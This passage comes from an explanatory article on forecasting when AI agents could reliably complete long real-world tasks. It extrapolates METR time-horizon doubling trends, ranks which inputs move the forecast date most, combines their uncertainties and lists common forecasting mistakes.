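| Strict | 2,000 hours | 80% | 33 | 14.0 doublings, 56 months: November 2030 | 12.7 doublings, 51 months: February 2031 |

In the middle reading, going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, which takes 3.4 doublings, and the fourfold success-rate factor adds two more. In the strict reading, the task length takes seven doublings, the success rate takes two, and the gap takes five.

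The strict forecaster requires a 50% horizon of 264,000 hours, or 132 work-years, on METR's scale. This is the reading at which the forecaster expects an agent to complete 2,000 hours of real work 80% of the time, though nobody would set a test task that long. Between GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first agent to reach 40 hours, the horizon doubled 9.4 times, and the strict reading requires more than that many further doublings. It also assumes that each of them takes the same four months, which the nearly flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve gives some reason to doubt.

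Changing the starting point moves the two later dates by only three months, though neither starting value is precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours. Using the central values, the horizon grew from 16 to 40 hours in eight months, doubling every six months. Starting from 8.5 hours, the doubling time would be under four months, and starting from 55 there would have been no growth. Two neighbouring readings therefore provide almost no information about the doubling time. The second starting date may also be a little late, because it is the day METR published the work-week horizon that Faisal relayed, not the release of the models that reached it. Starting from the release would move every date in the last column earlier by the weeks in between.

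The doubling time matters much more. If it is seven months instead of four, still starting from March 2026, the lenient date moves four months later, to December 2026. The middle date moves 16 months later, to May 2029, and the strict date 42 months later, to May 2034.

### Which input moves the date most

A forecaster can rank the inputs by how far the forecast date moves when one input goes from the low end of its range to the high end and the others stay at their centres. The ranges here are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Each centre is the geometric mean of the low and high ends, because the errors multiply.

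The range for the doubling time is 2.5 to 6.4 months. The high end is the 196 days that METR gives for its full series. The low end lies between METR's fastest published figure, 89 days, and the 69 days that would follow if the speed-up at Anthropic applied to the whole trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year now and threefold a year before 2024. These rates correspond to doublings every 3.6 and 7.6 months, so the older rate is slower than any in this range.

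The example uses a range of 16 to 100 hours for the present horizon, a factor of 2.5 either side of 40. This range is proportionally as wide as METR's interval for Mythos Preview, and the factor is close to the 2.3-fold shift ErnestScribbler got from a systematic error in the human times. A narrower range would be hard to justify. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

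The success rate stays at 80%. The factor for reaching it ranges from 3, about what a constant risk of failure implies, to 11, based on The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap ranges from 2 to 33. The forecaster guesses that the task length is between 40 and 700 hours.

| Input | Range | Centre | Months moved at a 4-month doubling time | At 2.5 months | At 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
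| Doubling time | 2.5 to 6.4 months | 4 months | 30 | – | – |
| Longest indivisible task | 40 to 700 hours | 167 hours | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| Benchmark gap | 2 to 33 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Present 50% horizon | 16 to 100 hours | 40 hours | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| Success-rate factor at 80% | 3 to 11 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Waiting | 0 to 6 months | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With every input at its central value, the agent needs 7.6 more doublings, which takes about 30 months and gives a date around the end of May 2029. The doubling time moves that date most, and it also determines the size of the shift in every other row except the last. Using a gap of 33 instead of 2 moves the date by 10 months if horizons double every 2.5 months and by 26 months if they double every 6.4. Naam notes that a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings under exponential growth. Seven doublings take a little over two years at four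 months each and just over four years at seven months each.

Waiting doesn't scale in this way. On the fastest trend, a six-month wait matters more than the whole range of the success-rate factor. On the slowest trend, it matters half as much as that range.

The ranking also depends on how far away the scenario is. The doubling-time range moves the date by 3.9 months for each remaining doubling. With fewer than about four doublings left, the task length and the gap each matter more than the doubling time. The middle reading is almost exactly at that point. For the strict reading, the doubling time alone moves the date by over four years.

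### Combining the ranges

Setting every input to its early end gives February 2027, and setting every input to its late end, including the six-month wait, gives October 2034. That span is far too wide for a 90% range. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five inputs other than the wait fall beyond their late ends is about one in three million.

The forecaster can combine the four inputs inside the brackets by adding their variances. The central 90% of a normal distribution is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so dividing each range's width in doublings by 3.3 gives its standard deviation. These are 1.25 doublings for the task length, 1.23 for the gap, 0.80 for the present horizon and 0.57 for the success-rate factor. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard deviation of 2.0 doublings around the central estimate of 7.6.

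The doubling time multiplies this total, so its uncertainty needs a different rule. If N is the number of doublings, μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation, then for independent errors

$$\text{Var}(DN) = \mu_D^2\sigma_N^2 + \mu_N^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_D^2\sigma_N^2$$

The mean doubling time is 4.2 months, slightly above the centre because the range extends further above it than below, and the standard deviation is 1.2 months. The three terms are about 70, 85 and 6, and the square root of their sum is just under 13 months. The second term is larger than the first, so uncertainty in the doubling time alone contributes more than the combined uncertainty in the four other inputs.

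With W at zero, the full distribution has a median of 30 months (May 2029) and a nine-in-ten range of 14 to 55 months (early 2028 to June 2031). The late end is further from the median than the early end because a slower trend makes every other error larger. If the forecaster knew that the doubling time was exactly four months, the range would shrink to 17 to 44 months. Knowing the task length exactly would reduce the standard deviation by about a tenth, and knowing the success-rate factor exactly would reduce it by only 2%. So a forecaster with limited time should work on the trend first, then on the task length and the gap.

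A simulation reaches the same result with less algebra. It draws a value for each input, applies the formula, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the dates. METR did this for the growth rate and the starting horizon when it set its 20-hour ceiling, drawing the two jointly. Joint draws are safer than separate ones, but METR notes that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated because the models attempt the same tasks. An error that raises every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, which partly justifies treating the growth rate and starting horizon as independent here.

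The task length and the gap are less likely to be independent, because a long task is probably also messy. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation rises from just under 13 months to just under 14.

This range of dates is an illustration, not a forecast. The scenario and its task length are invented, and every draw assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. METR's own extrapolation is conditional on there being no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. The dates also concern what agents could do, so the nine chances in ten are not the probability that the scenario will happen.

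### Four mistakes and what they cost

The easiest mistake is to count part of the gap twice. METR gives two separate reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not automate jobs: its task lengths are based on people with little context, and its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam's 33-fold gap may include both. If the strict forecaster's 2,000 hours are already those of a person with little context, the remaining gap is only 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold. The strict date, counted from November 2026, then moves from February 2031 to between September 2029 and May 2030. If the forecaster had instead copied the 2,000 hours from a published requirement that already allows for the gap, such as Kokotajlo's, G should be 1 and the date June 2029.

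Using total effort as the task length makes the date too late. Entering the scenario's total of 10,000 hours instead of 167 adds 5.9 doublings, which delays the date by about two years at a four-month doubling time and almost three and a half years at seven months. Total effort belongs in the success-rate factor, and only when many tasks must all succeed.

The opposite error is to treat a minimum requirement, such as METR's 20 hours, as a sufficient one. Entering 20 hours as L, with no other correction, gives July 2026, four months before the start. That date marks only when a short horizon stopped being a reason to rule those scenarios out, but the formula doesn't distinguish a minimum requirement from a sufficient one.

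Mixing success rates can push the date either way. Comparing an 80% requirement with the 40-hour horizon without applying the factor makes the date eight months too early. The date is eight months too late if someone starts from an 80% horizon, such as the four hours Naam gives for Mythos Preview, and applies the factor anyway. The gap of 33 is a ratio of 80% horizons. At 50% success the gap was nearer 18, so using 33 there adds between three and four months. Writing the success rate next to every horizon prevents most of these errors.

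Some of these errors also cancel, which makes them hard to spot from the result. A forecaster who enters 10,000 hours as the task length and leaves out both the success-rate factor and the gap gets 8.0 doublings, or 32 months, which is close to the fully corrected central estimate of 30 months.
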